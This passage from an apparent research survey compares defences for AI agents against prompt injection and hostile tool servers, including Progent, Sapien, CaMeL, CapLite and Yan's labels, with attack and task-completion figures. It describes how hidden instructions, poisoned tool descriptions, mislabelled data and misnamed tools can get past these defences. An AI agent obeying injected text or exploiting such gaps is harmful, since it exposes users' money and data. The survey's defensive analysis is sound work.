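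Rules of this kind also cannot handle every argument correctly. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that permissions for individual calls miss sensitive text sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination, and that strict permissions can block legitimate variation in arguments.

Shell commands are a harder case. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's rule format to an agent that writes free-form commands and blocked anything the rules did not allow. The agent completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks with three of the four models tested.

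### Policies that depend on earlier steps

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy refer to what the agent has already done. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy can require the agent to read the invoice list first, then pay only Acme, and only an amount on one of Acme's invoices. A model writes the policy before the agent starts, using the request and the tools' documentation but none of the outside text the agent will read.

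The researchers, most of them at Google, assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent and asked whether the policy would permit any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, while a list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a test with longer tasks and more than 600 tools, the policies ruled out 65% and the list 32%. Both rates were lower on Toolathlon because the attackers' goals used tools that the tasks needed.

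Agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks under Sapien, depending on the model. Some tasks failed because the policy's author could not see the data. In one case, the policy used "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the name in the database was "London Luxury".

Sapien can write a policy for a newly added tool without waiting for an administrator. But it assumes that tools behave as documented, and the documentation for third-party tools comes from the servers that provide them. A poisoned description would reach the model that writes the policy, so the protection against outside text does not cover descriptions of new tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects more broadly that most systems rely on an unchecked model to translate ordinary language into rules, so nothing guarantees that the rules express what the user meant.

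### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, a 2025 system, tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts facts such as an amount or a name from outside text. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy.

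An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore never reaches the model that plans the task. The instruction could still supply a false account number, but the interpreter would record that the number came from the invoice, and a policy could block payment to that account.

The policies matter as much as the labels, so someone has to write a suitable policy for each new tool. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

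CaMeL also needs to know the format of a tool's results in advance, because its program must process them before any model has seen them. Ordinary tool descriptions often omit that format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) added it to every description before testing and treats this as a modest, one-time task. The work is modest for a fixed set of tools, but it recurs whenever a server adds one. A tool that appears halfway through a task is also missing from the program.

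The labels can also be wrong. According to Aun and colleagues, CaMeL labels a result mainly from the tool's identity and the current call's inputs. If the server secretly kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and returned part of it, CaMeL could label the text as public. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an auditing program that also follows data through an agent's memory and across sessions. In 400 scenarios, the program found 93.5% of the flows it was looking for, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. But it examines records afterward, so it cannot stop a call.

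### The cost in lost tasks

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran several defences on the same 15 open-weight models, most of them small. IPIGuard fixes a plan of tool calls before the agent reads any results, and DRIFT checks calls against an expected sequence. CapLite is the researchers' own design. The table gives successful attacks out of 13,935 attempts and the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

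| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tokens (units of text) per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent let attacks through because the small models wrote poor policies. CaMeL rarely let attacks through, but with one model 68% of its programs would not run. Stronger models probably reduce these problems, since Progent with GPT-4o and Sapien with recent Gemini and Claude models lost few tasks. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between capability and such failures among the 15 models they tested, but these did not include the strongest available.

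Other tests also found drawbacks to CaMeL. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, another defence in the test, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. An organisation that handles routine documents might reasonably accept more successful attacks in order to complete more tasks, while one that moves money might not. CaMeL's overhead probably rises for agents that operate a whole computer. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), their plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo.

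CapLite avoids model-written rules. It classifies a tool by the verbs in its name and description, so `get_invoice` counts as reading and `send_payment` as writing. It denies any tool whose verbs it does not recognise. A write can go ahead only if its recipient, amount and similar details appear in the user's request or the user confirms them. The test left requests for confirmation unanswered and counted those tasks as failures, so in practice some of the recorded failures would only be extra prompts for the user.

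These fixed rules give every new tool an immediate decision. Like Sapien, however, CapLite relies on the tool's documentation being accurate, and a server could give the name `get_invoice` to a tool that deletes the invoice. *ToolFence* (2026) checks the tool, its effect and the origin of its arguments together. It reports far lower overhead than CaMeL's.

### Labels that a model writes for each new tool

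Yan built a proxy that has a model label each tool when it first appears in a server's list. The labels describe consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and the user's standing rules refer to those consequences. A rule against deletion then applies to any tool that deletes something, whatever its name or server.

On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the instructions, the model's full set of action labels matched people's labels in 69% of cases, and its label for the main action matched in 90%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so the results may be better for ordinary tools.

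Yan simulated a rule forbidding each kind of action to see what effect the errors would have. Using the model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model was confident in its wrong labels. The model also changed its action labels for five of ten difficult tools when it classified them repeatedly.

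Yan did not test misleading descriptions, so these figures probably understate the danger from a hostile server. The labels could help an administrator decide which new tools to review first, but Yan concludes that they are not reliable enough to be a security boundary by themselves.

### Which layers existing defences protect

The April 2026 analysis in *MCP-DPT* looked at 13 existing defences and 49 attacks. It assigned each attack to the part of the system best placed to stop it. The table gives the highest share of attacks that any one defence covers in each part, according to the paper's summary of percentages:

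| Part of the system | Best coverage | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard |
| Host | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client software | 36% | MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender and AIM-MCP |
| Server | 50% | MCP-Guardian and ToolHive |
| Network connection | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |

The researchers judged whether each defence was positioned to stop an attack, but did not run the attacks. Their 100% score for ToolHive against registry attacks is also unreliable. The summary gives MCIP-Guardian 0% for the same category, but a more detailed table lists MCIP-Guardian as covering several of these attacks and ToolHive as covering none.

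In both tables, most attacks on the host and the network connection are not covered by most of the defences. Weak host coverage matters most for new tools, because the host controls whether a new tool reaches the model and which rule applies to it. A company that buys a scanner for tool descriptions still has to control both elsewhere.

### One invoice tool under each design

Consider a finance team whose agent already uses an outside server. The server adds `get_invoice`, which takes an invoice number and returns the amount and the supplier's bank account. The tool could be honest, or it could leak other data, change records or return a false account number. The designs would treat it as follows:

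| Design | Decision on the first call | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding for review | Refuses until a person approves | Suspicious text or code that the reviewer notices | Behaviour that the reviewer cannot see or predict |
| AgentBound, for a local server | Runs the tool with the server's existing access | Reading other folders or contacting an unlisted address | Data hidden in a request to a permitted address |
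| Separate copies for each destination, for a local server | Runs the tool with only the data its destination may see | Salary data hidden in a permitted request | A false account number |
| Narrow credential | Lets the server read invoices and nothing else | Changes to supplier records | Copies that the operator keeps |
| Progent | Blocks the call unless the task's policy allows it | Payments outside the policy | A lookalike tool that seems relevant to the task |
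| Sapien | Allows the call if the task seems to need it | Payments that do not match an invoice the agent has read | A false invoice, or misleading documentation |
| CaMeL | Cannot plan the call without the result's format | A payment to an account from an untrusted source, if a policy forbids it | Data that the server keeps or mislabels |
| CapLite | Treats the tool as reading, because of its name | A payment to an account that the user has not confirmed | Deletion by a tool called `get_invoice` |
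| Yan's labels | Applies the user's rule for reading private data | An honest tool that the user wants to restrict | A wrong label or a misleading description |

None of these designs can verify that the account number is correct. The finance team could check the number against its own supplier records before paying, which works even if the server deliberately returns a false one. For the other dangers, holding the tool for review works well alongside a narrow credential. The hold keeps the agent from using the tool before someone has considered it, and the credential limits the damage if the reviewer makes a mistake.

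### A test that an operator can run

An organisation can check how its own host treats changes by running a harmless test server. The server needs one tool that does nothing except write a line to the server's log. The operator approves this tool, confirms that a call works, and then makes three changes, restoring the original setup after each:

| Change | Safe result | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|
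| Add a second tool with a name that no specific rule mentions | The host holds the tool or refuses the call | The call reaches the server's log without anyone having considered the tool |
| Deny the first tool, then rename the server in the host's configuration | The denial still applies, or the host reports that the rule no longer matches and refuses the call | The call reaches the log |
| Change a sentence in the approved tool's description, then add an argument | The host holds the tool after each change | The model receives the new definition without a review |

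For each change, the operator should record the host's version, the rule that matched, the decision, and whether the definition reached the model. The record should distinguish prompts from calls that a rule allowed. The server's log gives separate evidence of whether the call ran.

The operator should repeat the test in an unattended run, in each permission mode that employees use, and after every host update. If the organisation uses plugins, the operator can also install the test server through a plugin, since this may change the server's qualified name.
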